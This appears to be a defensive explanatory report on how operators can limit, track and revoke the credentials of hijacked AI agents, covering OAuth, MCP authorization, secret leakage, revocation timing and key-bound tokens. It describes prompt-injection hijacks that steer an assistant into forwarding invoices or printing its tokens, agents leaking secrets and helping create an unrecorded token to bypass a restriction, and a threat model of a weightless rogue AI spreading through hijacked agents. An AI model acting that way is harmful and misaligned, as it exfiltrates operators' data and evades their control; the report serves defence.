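# Limiting and revoking the access of hijacked AI agents

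## What gives a hijacked agent its power

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary program code carries them out. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question about an invoice, an agent can open the mailbox, find the invoice and pay it. To do this, it needs permission from the mail and payment services, which it shows as any program does, by presenting a credential. A credential is a secret or signed statement, such as a password, key, token or certificate, that a service accepts as proof of identity or permission. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. A hijacked agent is a legitimate agent that follows someone other than its operator or user, because an attacker either planted instructions in something it read or took over the software it runs in.

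The hijacker does not need to break into the mailbox or the payment account, because the agent already has access to both. How much harm a hijack can do therefore depends mostly on which credentials the agent holds, what they allow, and how soon someone can revoke them.

An AI office assistant at a company of a few hundred people might read and send mail for employees who have connected their mailboxes. It might also store files and start servers in the company's cloud account, and order from suppliers through a purchasing account backed by a company card. Some of these accounts belong to employees and some to the assistant itself. An account or credential that belongs to software is called a non-human identity.

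### One order, step by step

An employee asks the assistant to find the quote the paper supplier mailed last week, place the same order again, and save the confirmation in the team folder.

Before any of this, the employee must have connected her mailbox to the assistant. Most web services handle such connections with a family of standards called OAuth. Her browser opens a page run by the mail provider, where she signs in and approves the access. The provider's authorization server then gives the assistant an access token. This server is an issuer, meaning it creates credentials and can withdraw them. The token's scope is the set of actions and resources it allows, which might include reading and sending mail but not deleting it. The assistant may also receive a refresh token, which lasts longer and is used only to obtain new access tokens. By approving the access, the employee has made a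 delegation, meaning she has passed part of her own authority to the assistant.

The assistant's code then sends her request, with a list of the available tools, to the company that hosts the model. This call needs its own credential. According to *Authentication*, in Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models, customers can send a fixed API key with every request or exchange an identity from their cloud provider for a short-lived token. Both are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them.

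The model outputs a structured text request that names a tool and its arguments, here a mail search for the supplier's name. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The operator's code runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which either outputs another tool request or finishes. Ordering the paper may take half a dozen turns of this loop. Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers instead of leaving them to the operator's code.

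Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. The protocol's current rules, *Authorization* (2026), require the agent to attach an access token to every web request it makes to a protected tool server, and the server must check that the token was issued for that server. The server answers an invalid or expired token with error code 401, and a valid token with too narrow a scope with 403. But authorization is optional in the protocol, and tool servers that communicate with the agent locally take their credentials from the environment (settings on the machine).

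The last hop runs from the tool server to the mail service. The mail service is a relying service, meaning it receives a credential and decides whether to act on the request. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) forbids the tool server to pass on the token it got from the assistant (*Authorization Security Considerations*, 2026), so the server needs a separate token from the mail service's own issuer. South (2025) noted in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the identity standards body OpenID Foundation, that MCP had not fully standardised this hop, which often relied on custom implementations.

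| Step | Credential presented | Who checks it | What a refusal stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee opens the assistant | Her company login | The operator's sign-in system | New requests from her |
| Assistant calls the model | API key or short-lived token | The model provider | The next turn of the loop, whatever the tool |
| Assistant calls the mail tool | Access token for that tool server | The tool server | Use of that tool |
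| Tool server calls the mail service | Separate token for the mail service | The mail service | Mail requests made with that token |

### What the checks establish

A service uses authentication to check who is making a request and authorization to decide what they may do. South explains that when an agent makes the request, the service should authenticate both the agent's software and the user who delegated the task. Often the service identifies only the user. The agent's actions then appear in the logs as the user's, so an investigator cannot later tell them apart.

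Authorization is the coarser of the two in practice. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that an ordinary scope for sending mail does not encode the recipient, the content or the task. The mail service can confirm that the assistant may send mail, but it has no record that the employee wanted paper.

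Access also has to be decided separately at each boundary. In an example from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), an assistant prepares a report from approved records. Its permission to read a record does not include permission to send it to an outside processor or to the report's recipient. The principle is sound, but an assistant with one broad token for reading files and another for sending mail passes both checks, even when it reads the supplier contracts and mails them to a stranger.

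Agents can in turn delegate to sub-agents. If the office assistant asks a sub-agent to compare three quotes, the sub-agent needs access to three messages, not the company card. Attenuation means narrowing a credential when it is passed on, so that the recipient can do less than the sender. If operators skip this step, whoever hijacks the sub-agent gets all the access the main agent had.

### Three cases

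Hijacks differ in where the credentials end up, and a defence that works well in one case can be useless in another.

**Steered in place.** The supplier's message contains hidden instructions to forward all invoices to an outside address. The model reads them along with the quote and complies. This attack, called prompt injection, works because language models do not reliably separate instructions from data. The assistant uses its own valid credentials from its usual machine, so it passes every check in the table.

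*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents on the shared computing clusters that scientists use, where an agent inherits its user's login tickets, keys and job permissions. Because clusters typically organise file access by user and not by project, an agent working on one dataset can open any others its user is allowed to read. To hijack the agent, an attacker only has to leave instructions in a file header or a shared temporary folder. The data can then leave inside the agent's encrypted calls to its model, which the site has already approved. However, the requests all come from software the operator runs, so the operator can stop them by stopping that software.

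**Copied credentials.** The hidden text might instead tell the assistant to print its stored tokens into a reply. The attacker can then use them from another computer, without the agent. According to the Model Context Protocol guidance, requests made with tokens stolen from a client's storage or a server's logs look legitimate to the service that receives them. Shutting down the assistant doesn't stop the attacker, who keeps access until the tokens expire or the issuer revokes them, which means ending their validity early. A key-bound token would be harder to abuse, because whoever uses it must also prove they have a particular private key.

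Copies of an agent inherit the original's limits. In *SAGA* (2025), a proposed architecture for governing agents, only users can register an agent, so an agent that replicates itself produces a copy with the same identity and keys. Tokens shared with another agent stop working when they expire, when they reach a maximum number of requests, or when the original agent is deactivated by its owner or removed by a contact.

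A hijacked agent can gain power by finding credentials that its operator never gave it. For example, an assistant might search old mail and find the password to a shared accounting system, or read a cloud key from a settings file. Revoking every credential on the operator's list would then leave the agent with some access, possibly without anyone knowing what it can still reach.

An agent can also widen its access by asking for more. When a tool server refuses a request with a 403 error, the Model Context Protocol rules encourage an agent acting for a user to request a token that adds scopes to those it already had. Tabata (2026) explains in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that long tasks may need additional privileges as new information comes in. This is reasonable for a legitimate task, but a hijacked agent can send the same request to a busy employee, who may approve it. Surapani and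 colleagues describe a more gradual expansion, in which an agent approved to read a calendar later gains access to mail, files or payments without any change to its code. They recommend requiring new approval for every added tool.

Giving an agent powerful credentials is risky even when there is no attacker. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilt reported agent incidents offline and reproduced the harm in 89% of 108 replications. Most of the incidents with real-world harm involved no attacker; the agent was doing its task and missed an ordinary hazard. The paper recommends keeping production credentials, which open live systems, away from agents.

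A single hijack can involve all these cases. For example, a message steers the assistant into finding a cloud key and emailing it out, and the attacker then uses the copy.

### An AI without weights of its own

A criminal who loses control of the assistant can still plan the next move, but a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside anyone's control, may not be able to. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) treats the weights as a barrier to self-replication because a rogue frontier system would have to steal or recreate its own, and the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and substantially more hardware.

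A rogue AI that holds no model weights could still work through other people's agents. Its plans would survive as text in messages, files and the notes that agents keep between sessions, and each hijacked agent's model would read that text and continue the plans. The hijacked agents would supply everything else: accounts with services, the computers they run on, access to a model, and the money to pay for the computers and the model.

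For such a system, it matters a great deal which credential the operator revokes first. If the operator starts with the office assistant's mail token, the loop keeps running. The model receives the 401 error as one more result and can call the cloud tool instead, look for another password, or prompt the employee to reconnect her mailbox, which she might well do. If the hijacker controls the assistant's code, the web search and code execution that Anthropic hosts also remain available, because they run inside the model call.

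Revoking the model credential has a wider effect, because it stops the agent's loop and no tool gets new instructions from it. But actions already under way can continue, and the tokens for mail, cloud and purchasing remain valid. Zhou and Zhang note that a delegated agent can continue after its parent has changed plans, and that a queued message can outlast the approval behind it. A thief who has copied the tokens can also still use them by hand, without the model.

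The cut also applies only in one place, so a rogue AI with a second host or a stolen model key can use it to resume from its notes. It might move to a model with public weights, possibly a less capable one, on a rented server. Every model that completed the replication experiments in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* is publicly available. After such a move, the AI would no longer need a model provider, but it would still need the server and a way to pay for it.

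### Cut-off time

Cut-off time is the time from the start of a hijack until services refuse the agent's requests. It has three parts. Detection lasts until a person or a monitoring system notices the hijack. Decision lasts until someone with the authority to revoke the agent's access orders it. Propagation lasts until that order reaches every service that would otherwise accept the agent's credential.

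Suppose the office assistant reads the poisoned message at 9:00. An alert about unusual forwarding goes off at 9:40. An administrator phones the purchasing department and then, at 10:10, orders the assistant's access revoked. The last service stops accepting its tokens at 10:25. The cut-off time is 85 minutes, and it would have been 15 minutes shorter if the revocation had reached every service instantly.

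Detection can be very fast under good conditions. Li and colleagues built a monitor that compares an agent's file access, network connections and tool use with limits derived from its task. It checked once a second and detected all four kinds of attack tested, with a median delay of under a second. But the researchers had implemented the attacks themselves and ran them on a cluster whose scheduler and monitoring the defender controls. The office assistant's operator sees only part of what happens at the mail provider and suppliers, which are other companies.

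Decisions are slow partly because a false alarm is disruptive. If the administrator shuts off the assistant by mistake, nobody can order anything until it is back. Milder measures make it easier to act early. The monitor that Li and colleagues describe slows an agent down for a minor violation, withdraws file permissions for a moderate one, suspends the job for a severe one, and ends the job and revokes its credentials only for a critical one. It does all this without waiting for a person. Anthropic lets customers disable an API key and enable it again later, whereas deleting a key is permanent.

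How quickly a revocation takes effect depends on the service. OpenAI's *API Overview* states that revoking an API key takes effect "within a few seconds", while most other changes that affect how a key authenticates spread within 15 minutes but can take longer. Those times apply to one company revoking its own keys on its own servers, but the office assistant holds credentials from several issuers, so cutting it off takes as long as the slowest revocation that matters.

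The damage done before access is revoked also depends on scope and speed. Scope is what the hijacker can do, and speed is how much gets done per minute. An agent takes its next step as soon as the model answers, at any hour. Capping the number of requests or the amount spent limits the loss even when nobody is watching, which a short token lifetime does only partly. The benefit of revoking access quickly differs across the assistant's three kinds of access. Rented servers are billed by the hour, so each minute saved is worth about the same. Orders for goods can sometimes be cancelled before they ship. A mailbox may be copied in the first few minutes, after which revoking the token protects only mail that has yet to arrive.

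## Keeping track of machine credentials

When the administrator orders the office assistant's access revoked at 10:10, the operator has to know which credentials the assistant holds and tell each issuer which ones to revoke. A key that isn't on any list keeps working until it expires, and many keys have no expiry date.

On GitHub, the largest host of program code, an employee can create a classic personal access token, which lets a program use the employee's own access to the company's code. According to GitHub, the organisation's owners cannot directly see these tokens. They can revoke one if they know its value, or bar all tokens of this kind. Suppose an agent using such a token is hijacked while the employee who made it is on a plane. The owners must either wait for the employee or cut off every program that uses a classic token, unless the company enforces single sign-on through GitHub's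 enterprise plan, which lets owners withdraw one token's authorisation.

### What an agent holds

The office assistant might use five kinds of non-human identity or credential, and no single console shows them all.

| Kind | What it is | In the office assistant | Where the operator can list it |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | A fixed secret string from one supplier | Access to the model and the purchasing account | Each supplier's console, one at a time |
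| Service account | An account that belongs to software, often with keys of its own | File storage in the company cloud | The cloud provider's console |
| OAuth grant | A user's standing approval, which yields new tokens | Each connected mailbox | The mail provider's administration pages |
| Cloud role | Permissions that a program takes on for a limited time | Starting servers | The cloud provider's console |
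| Workload certificate | A signed statement that ties a running program to a private key | Connections to internal tools | The operator's own certificate server |

Sub-agents lengthen the list, because they may have independent credentials, as Surapani and colleagues point out.

Estimates of how many machine identities a company has are rough. Identra's *What is the OWASP Non-Human Identity Top 10?* cites a 2025 survey by the security company CyberArk that found 82 machine identities for every human one. GitGuardian's *OWASP Top 10 Non-Human Identity Risks* puts the ratio at 100 to 1. CyberArk and GitGuardian both sell products for managing these identities, and survey respondents can only report the ones they know about.

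### From creation to retirement

The easiest time to record a credential is when someone creates it. The record should list the credential's purpose and scope, the programs that use it, and a named owner. The owner matters most in an emergency, when the administrator needs someone who can say at once what will break if the credential stops working.

Tenable's *1.4 Ensure That There Are Only GCP-Managed Service Account Keys*, a configuration check for Google's cloud, recommends avoiding customer-managed keys altogether. Customers who manage a key have to store, distribute, rotate, revoke and recover it, and protect it from unauthorised users. Such a key expires 10 years after it is created. Google replaces the keys it manages about once a week, and nobody can download them.

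An operator's record of where its secrets are stored tends to become inaccurate. The operator can keep them in a vault, a service that stores secrets and hands them to approved programs, but people and programs then make copies. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) measured this copying with data from Shai-Hulud 2, a malicious program that spread through software packages and collected credentials. Across 6,943 infected machines, GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret was stored in about eight places on the same machine, and GitGuardian found more than ten secrets on 44% of the machines. Most of the machines were servers that build and test software, so the sample doesn't represent office computers, but coding agents often work on machines like these.

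Rotation means replacing a credential, on a schedule or after a suspected leak. Suspension disables a credential, but the operator can re-enable it. Retirement ends the identity for good when the agent or project is finished.

Companies often leave accounts and keys in place after they are no longer needed. OWASP, a foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, calls this improper offboarding and put it at the top of its 2025 list for non-human identities. The list also includes secret leakage, excessive privileges, long-lived secrets and the reuse of one identity. Reuse is a particular problem in a hijack because if two agents share a key, an operator can't cut off one without cutting off the other. Among GitGuardian's customers, long-lived secrets overdue for replacement made up 60% of the problems its software flagged, while public leaks made up 5%.

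### How many keys leak, and how many still work

GitGuardian scans new public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub. In 2025 it found 28.65 million new hardcoded secrets, which are credentials written directly into code or configuration files. The company reports a 34% rise from 2024, using a revised 2024 figure of about 21 million. It had originally published 23.77 million for that year, which would make the rise about a fifth, but it has since reprocessed its data back to 2021 with a better filter for false positives. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cautions that the 23.77 million figure was a vendor's measurement, not a census, and that detecting a secret does not establish that it worked.

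GitGuardian's retests are more informative. Every year it checks whether secrets it once confirmed as valid still work. In January 2026, 64% of the secrets from 2022 still worked, as did 66% from 2023, 70% from 2024 and 77% from 2025. The share for 2022 had been nearly 70% a year earlier, so owners had revoked few of the remaining secrets since then. These figures cover only the kinds of secret GitGuardian can test, and by its own estimate about 10% of valid secrets can do little harm. The company sells software for finding and managing leaked secrets, so it gains from alarming numbers.

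*Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) gives some independent academic support. The researchers searched about 10 million websites, as a browser would load them, for credentials to 14 services, including cloud, payment and AI providers. Pattern matching produced about 2 million candidates, but only 1,748 worked when tested with harmless requests. Nearly all the rejected candidates matched a broad pattern for GitHub tokens, which also fits tracking codes and other harmless strings.

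Counts of leaked secrets are hard to interpret when the secrets haven't been tested. For example, *Revisiting Third-Party Library Detection* (2025) reported 829,580 leaked secrets in 682 open-source projects, or 19.2% of the projects scanned. But 803,293 of those secrets were generic API keys, a category prone to false matches.

The working keys that Demir and colleagues found had been public for 12 months on average, judging by archived copies of the same pages. The 119 GitHub tokens gave access to 9,720 repositories (project folders), and one token gave access to 3,496. Of the keys exposed in JavaScript files, 62% appeared only in bundles that build tools had assembled for publication, so an operator that scans only its source code would miss them.

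GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. In 28% of the incidents it recorded in 2025, the secret appeared only outside code, in chat and task-tracking tools such as Slack and Jira. Code scanners miss these secrets, but a hijacked agent with access to the messages could find them.

### Secrets that agents spill

Agents also expose secrets without an attacker. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case that the security vendor NordLayer observed. An engineer asked a coding assistant to review some changes, and the project's instructions pointed it to a file containing the access token it needed. The file also held production passwords and credentials for personnel and business-intelligence systems. In each of 10 sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service.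 Once, it found a copy of the project without the file and instead printed all the computer's environment variables, which contained more passwords.

When an agent reads a file that contains a key, the key goes to the model provider with the rest of the conversation, and the operator's code may also save it in a log. Neither copy will be on the operator's list of where the key is stored. A separate program can prevent this by holding the key and making requests for the agent.

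Code written with agents can carry secrets too. GitGuardian found that 3.2% of public commits naming the coding agent Claude Code as co-author in 2025 contained a secret, against 1.5% of all public commits. The Claude Code rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for human-only commits. The yearly figure is hard to reconcile with the monthly ones, since 3.2% is higher than the peak. Claude Code commits were also about twice as long for much of the year, which gave each one more room for a secret, and a person still decided what to publish. The evidence better supports a higher rate in mid-2025 than a lasting difference.

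Connecting an agent to its tools creates another way for credentials to leak. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in public MCP configuration files in 2025, and 2,117 of them worked when it found them. Some official setup guides have users write the key directly into the file.

Agents can also help create credentials that nobody records. In a second case from NordLayer, a company's MCP connection kept an assistant out of its internal documentation. An employee asked whether a new API token would get around this, and the assistant confirmed that it did. If an administrator had later revoked the official connection, the token would still have worked.

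### When a code host finds a key

For keys that reach public code, GitHub runs a scheme that can cut out the human delay. GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program* sets out how it works:

1. An issuer gives GitHub a pattern that describes its keys. A distinctive prefix and a built-in checksum reduce false matches.
2. GitHub scans public repositories and public packages on npm, a library of JavaScript software, for that pattern.
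3. When it finds a match, GitHub sends the issuer a signed message with the key, its type and usually the address where it appeared.
4. The issuer checks the signature, to make sure that the message came from GitHub, and then checks whether the key is real.
5. The issuer revokes the key, issues a new one or contacts the owner. GitHub's *Secret scanning for partners* leaves this choice to the issuer.

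GitHub (2021) said the whole process took a few seconds when it added OpenAI and two other issuers that disable keys automatically. GitHub can also stop a leak earlier by blocking a commit that contains a known type of key. GitHub's *Improvements to secret scanning and public monitoring* (2026) shows that the company was still adding key types in July 2026. New AI services can become popular before the scanners cover them, as GitGuardian illustrates with the 113,000 DeepSeek keys it found in 2025. Such keys would be useful to a rogue AI that has no weights of its own.

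Several issuers revoke or disable a leaked key without waiting for its owner:

- **Model providers.** Anthropic's *API key best practices* promises automatic deactivation of keys that GitHub reports. OpenAI immediately disables keys it detects anywhere on the public internet or inside a published app.
- **Code and office tools.** GitHub revokes its own tokens when someone pushes them to a public repository, according to GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation*. Atlassian, which makes Jira, scans public repositories periodically and revokes tokens "after a short while", as Atlassian's *API tokens are revoked automatically when used in public spaces* puts it.
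- **Cloud and payments.** Google Cloud has disabled leaked service account keys by default since June 2024, though customers can opt out. The payment company Paddle revokes leaked keys automatically, according to Paddle's *Automatic detection and disabling of exposed API keys* (2025).

Others leave the decision to the customer. Cloudsmith, which hosts software packages, notifies the user and the workspace owners and asks them to revoke or rotate the key. The online notary service Proof tells customers to create a replacement before they revoke the leaked key, so that their systems keep running.

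Amazon's cloud business, AWS, leaves the key valid but attaches a list of forbidden actions to its account. The list in AWS's current policy, last edited in March 2026, includes starting servers, creating new keys, reading stored files and calling AWS-hosted models. Existing resources keep running. The list does not include shutting down servers or reading AWS's own secrets vault, so a key that allowed these actions still allows them. The UK Ministry of Justice's *IAM Exposed Credential Detection and Response* calls this quarantine limited, and the ministry's cloud platform adds its own automatic response.

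*What happens when you leak AWS credentials* describes a small test in which Hercz deliberately published a working key on GitHub in March 2023. AWS applied its quarantine restrictions after 67 seconds. A stranger's automated tool started using the key 13 seconds later, and the warning email arrived just under two minutes after the leak. The stranger got nothing, mainly because Hercz had given the key almost no permissions. The logged reason for the refusal was a missing permission, not the quarantine.

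The scheme doesn't cover most of the ways a hijacked agent's keys might leak. When GitHub finds a key in a private repository with scanning switched on, it alerts the repository's administrators and the person who committed the key, but not the issuer. A key that an agent emails to an attacker never appears in public. When a key is exposed on a website, somebody usually has to find the owner and write to them. Demir and colleagues sent 9,746 such emails, and 58% bounced.

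### Replacing a key without revoking it

A leaked key has to be disabled, because it can still work after its owner deletes it from view or issues a new one. After receiving those emails, many owners removed keys from view without disabling them. Within 14 days, the number of keys on display at the notified websites fell by half, from 1,405 to 706, but the number that still worked fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. After 172 days, 660 still worked, and the number on display had risen again to 1,019, probably because developers had republished old keys by accident.

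Anyone who copied a key while it was public can keep using it after the page changes. Code repositories also retain the key, because they store every earlier version. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* reports a test in which GitGuardian pointed an AI attack agent at a simulated repository containing nine credentials. Whenever the agent investigated, it found eight of them, including one deleted in the commit after it was added. It began searching within 13 seconds, even when its instructions didn't mention credentials.

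Rotation also fails if the operator leaves the old key active, because a thief can keep using it after the company's programs switch to the new one. Revoking the old key is risky, though, because it may also be in build systems, server images and a contractor's scripts, and any program the operator has forgotten will break. GitGuardian says that many teams facing this risk do nothing. A good inventory helps by listing the programs that need the new key.

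In routine rotation, the operator creates the new key, moves every program to it, suspends the old key to see whether anything fails, and then deletes it. In a hijack, the operator should revoke the old key first, even if that causes an outage. The operator also has to stop the hijacked agent before issuing the replacement, or the hijacker will receive the new key too. The article in Help Net Security advises checking the logs afterwards for new keys, accounts and permissions that the exposed identity created, because these are separate credentials and may still work after the original is revoked.

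### When the list is out of date

One objection to keeping an inventory is that it soon becomes inaccurate, because employees connect new tools every week and agents can create accounts or start other agents faster than anyone records them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *We Are Fixing the Wrong Problem in Non-Human Identity Security* argues that companies keep trying to govern software identities with models that were designed for human users and do not suit autonomous systems.

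The alternative is to issue credentials at run time. A program starts without a stored key, proves its identity to an issuer, and receives a credential for the service it needs. GitGuardian recommends moving to this model as fast as a company's systems allow, and names SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running programs, as one way to do it. The issuer records each credential it creates, so no one has to compile the list by hand. The credentials also expire, so forgotten ones stop working even if no one finds them.

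This makes the inventory smaller, but the operator still needs to know which programs may request credentials, what they may request and who is responsible for them. A hijacked agent with a legitimate identity can keep requesting new credentials until someone revokes its permission. Many suppliers still issue only fixed API keys, and old keys keep working after a company adopts the new system. Blocking the creation of new keys helps, but someone with enough access can lift the block. Google Cloud's *Want your cloud to be more secure?* therefore advises customers who have disabled service account keys to keep searching their logs for policy changes and newly created keys.

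## Short-lived and key-bound tokens

Credentials issued at run time usually expire within minutes or hours, which limits how long a thief can use a copy. Expiry does much less to limit a hijacked agent that still runs on its operator's machine, because the agent's software keeps renewing the credential.

### Access tokens and refresh tokens

Suppose the mail provider gives the office assistant access tokens that last 15 minutes. The employee approved the connection once, in her browser, and doesn't want to approve it again four times an hour, so the provider also issued a refresh token. Shortly before each access token expires, the assistant's code sends the refresh token to the provider's authorization server and gets a new access token without involving anyone.

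Refresh tokens improve security because they let issuers keep access tokens short-lived and narrow in scope, according to *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. But a refresh token is also more useful to a thief than an access token, since it represents all the access the user approved.

The IETF requires issuers to protect the refresh tokens of programs that have no credential of their own, such as phone apps. The issuer must either bind the refresh token to a key or replace it at every use and cancel the old one. If the issuer uses replacement and a thief copies a token, either the thief or the legitimate program will eventually present a cancelled one. The issuer can't tell which of them presented it, so it revokes the current refresh token, and the user has to approve the connection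 again.

Shorter-lived access tokens make this alarm go off sooner, because the legitimate program renews more often. But the alarm only works if both parties renew. If the operator notices something odd and switches the assistant off without revoking its tokens, the thief can keep renewing alone.

### Proving what a program is

An authorization server also needs to know which program is asking for a token. Many programs identify themselves with a fixed secret, which can leak like any other key. The draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by engineers from OpenAI, AWS, Okta and other companies, rejects fixed API keys for identifying agents. It recommends giving each agent a short-lived credential when it starts, and names SPIFFE as a proven way to do so.

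SPIRE is software that implements the SPIFFE standard. It has a central server and a small helper program on each machine. Encryption Consulting, a security firm, describes how it issues an identity:

1. The helper proves to the server which machine it is on, for example with an identity document from the cloud provider.
2. When another program asks for an identity, the helper inspects that program through the operating system or platform. It might check which user account the program runs under, or which software image it started from.
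3. The server compares these facts with entries registered in advance. If they match, it signs an identity document, called an SVID, for the program.
4. The helper renews the document before it expires.

According to SecureW2's *Workload Identity*, an SVID is either a certificate with a matching private key, which lasts an hour by default, or a signed token, which lasts five minutes by default. The token is a bearer token, usable by anyone who has it, so its short lifetime is its main protection against theft. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* explains that hourly renewal is practical only because the software delivers new keys automatically.

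An SVID identifies the program but does not give it permission to act. To get permission, the assistant presents the SVID, instead of a fixed secret, to an authorization server and receives an OAuth access token.

### Binding a token to a key

Key-binding makes a copied token useless without a private key that never leaves the agent's machine.

One way to do this is DPoP, an addition to OAuth defined in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), also known as RFC 9449. The assistant's software creates a private key and a matching public key. When it requests an access token, it attaches a proof, a short statement signed with the private key. The issuer then ties the token to the public key.

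Every later request needs a new proof containing the type of web request, the address it goes to, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the access token. The relying service checks the proof's signature against the public key tied to the token, and refuses the request if anything doesn't match.

Someone who finds the token in a log can't use it, because they can't sign a proof. A malicious tool server that receives the token can't use it at another service either. A thief who also captures a proof can only repeat a request of the same type to the same address, and only for the seconds or minutes that the service accepts that proof. If the service remembers the identifiers of proofs it has seen, the repeated request fails too. Fett and colleagues note that this check isn't always feasible, for instance when several servers behind one address share no records.

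The other common method uses mutual TLS. TLS encrypts web connections, and normally only the server shows a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client also shows one and proves that it holds the matching private key. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705), by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, describes how the issuer links the access token to a fingerprint of the client's certificate. If a request arrives over a connection with a different certificate, the relying service must refuse it with a 401 error.

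Mutual TLS works well with SPIFFE, which already gives every program a certificate. It is harder to use where a proxy or load balancer ends the encrypted connection and opens another, because the service behind it doesn't receive the client's certificate directly. DPoP avoids this problem because the client sends its proof inside the request.

Neither method protects against an attacker inside the client. Fett and colleagues warn that an attacker who can run code there can create valid proofs for as long as the client is online, even if special hardware prevents the key from being copied. The attacker could also sign proofs dated in the future and copy them elsewhere to use later. A service can block these future-dated proofs by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that the service supplied.

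An attacker who steers an agent doesn't need to run any code, because when the model outputs a request to forward the invoices, the operator's own software signs the proof and sends the request. If the private key sits in a file the agent can read, hidden instructions can also make the agent copy the key along with the token, which then protects the operator no better than a bearer token. Kasselman and colleagues therefore say that the model must never have access to the agent's credentials.

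### How much a stolen token allows

Where a service accepts bearer tokens, the damage from a stolen one depends on how fast the thief works and how long the token lasts. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, expresses this as a formula:

unauthorised operations = request rate × token lifetime

Before a one-minute token expires, a person who makes one request a second can make 60 requests, while software that makes 10,000 a second can make 600,000. Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, concludes that an agent's speed should count as a security risk in its own right.

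The paper compares a token to a copy of data in a processor's cache. When the original changes, the copy becomes out of date, and the system needs some way to stop programs from relying on it. Parakhin adapts four methods from chip design, each of which sets a different limit on the operations an agent can perform after the issuer begins a revocation:

- **Eager:** the issuer tells every holder at once. The limit is the request rate times the network delay.
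- **Lazy:** the agent checks at intervals whether its token is still valid. The limit is the request rate times the sum of the network delay and the interval.
- **Lease:** nobody sends a message, and the token works until it expires. The limit is the request rate times the lifetime.
- **Use-limited:** the token works for a fixed number of operations, after which the agent must ask the issuer for another. The limit is that number, however fast the agent works.

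Parakhin tested the methods only in simulation, with 1 to 10 agents and time measured in abstract steps called ticks. The results are averages over 10 runs.

| Simulated case | Eager | Lazy | Lease | Use-limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent updating sales records, 100 operations per tick | 500 | 2,400 | 6,000 | 50 |
| Ten slower agents in a chain of payment approvals | 14.9 | 35.3 | 29.9 | 32.3 |
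| Five agents, with a sudden burst of activity | 108.0 | 10.8 | 2,950.8 | 16.0 |

Parakhin emphasises the 120-fold gap between the lease and use-limited results in the sales case. The gap follows directly from the settings, a lease lifetime of 60 ticks and a limit of 50 uses. With a lifetime of 5 ticks, the lease would have allowed 500 operations, the same as eager revocation. In the burst case, the tokens lasted 3,000 ticks but the simulation ran for only 300, so no token could expire.

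The paper also reports that the sales results match the formulas exactly, which is unsurprising because the simulated agent worked at a constant rate. The match for the lazy method depends on a network delay of 1 tick. The scenario specifies 5 ticks, which would give 2,800 operations instead of 2,400.

The agents in the payment case worked slowly, so they took a long time to use up their 60 operations, and the use limit did slightly worse than simple expiry. The simulations suggest that use limits help most when an agent is fast and its tokens would otherwise last a long time.

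### An agent that keeps renewing

The formula gives the total damage only when the attacker cannot get another token, as when a thief has copied an access token and nothing else. An agent steered by an attacker can renew its token, so the formula covers only its last token, after the issuer has stopped granting new ones.

For example, suppose the mail service issues 15-minute tokens and accepts at most 100 calls a minute from the assistant. If a thief copies a token when it is 5 minutes old, the thief can make at most 1,000 calls in the 10 minutes before it expires.

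Now suppose hidden instructions take control of the assistant where it runs. The operator takes 120 minutes to detect the hijack and decide to act. During that time, the assistant keeps renewing its token and makes up to 12,000 calls. The operator then has the issuer refuse further renewals. If the assistant renewed its token just before the refusal, that token works for another 15 minutes, which allows up to 1,500 more calls, for a total of 13,500. If the operator can instead revoke the current token, and the revocation reaches the mail service in 1 minute, the total is 12,100.

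The following table repeats the calculation for other lifetimes, assuming the thief copies the token as soon as the issuer creates it.

| Token lifetime | Most calls with a copied token | Most calls by a steered agent if the issuer refuses renewal after 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 6,000 | 18,000 |
| 15 minutes | 1,500 | 13,500 |
| 5 minutes | 500 | 12,500 |
| 1 minute | 100 | 12,100 |

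Shorter token lifetimes do little against an agent steered in place as long as renewal is automatic. Cutting the lifetime from 15 minutes to 5 prevents two-thirds of the calls made with a copied token, but only 7% of the steered agent's calls. Halving the time for detection and decision would prevent 6,000 of the steered agent's calls, or 44%.

A thief who copies the refresh token and can use it without the agent's key or secret is in much the same position as the steered agent. Both can keep renewing their access until the issuer refuses, and the lifetime of each access token only limits how long access continues after that.

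### Checking before renewal

A short token lifetime would help more if a hijacked agent sometimes failed to renew its token. Kasselman and colleagues propose that issuers reassess the agent and its surroundings at every renewal. They list many kinds of evidence an issuer could use, including measurements of the agent's software, its configuration, the machine it runs on and its operational state. Riskier uses might require several independent kinds of evidence.

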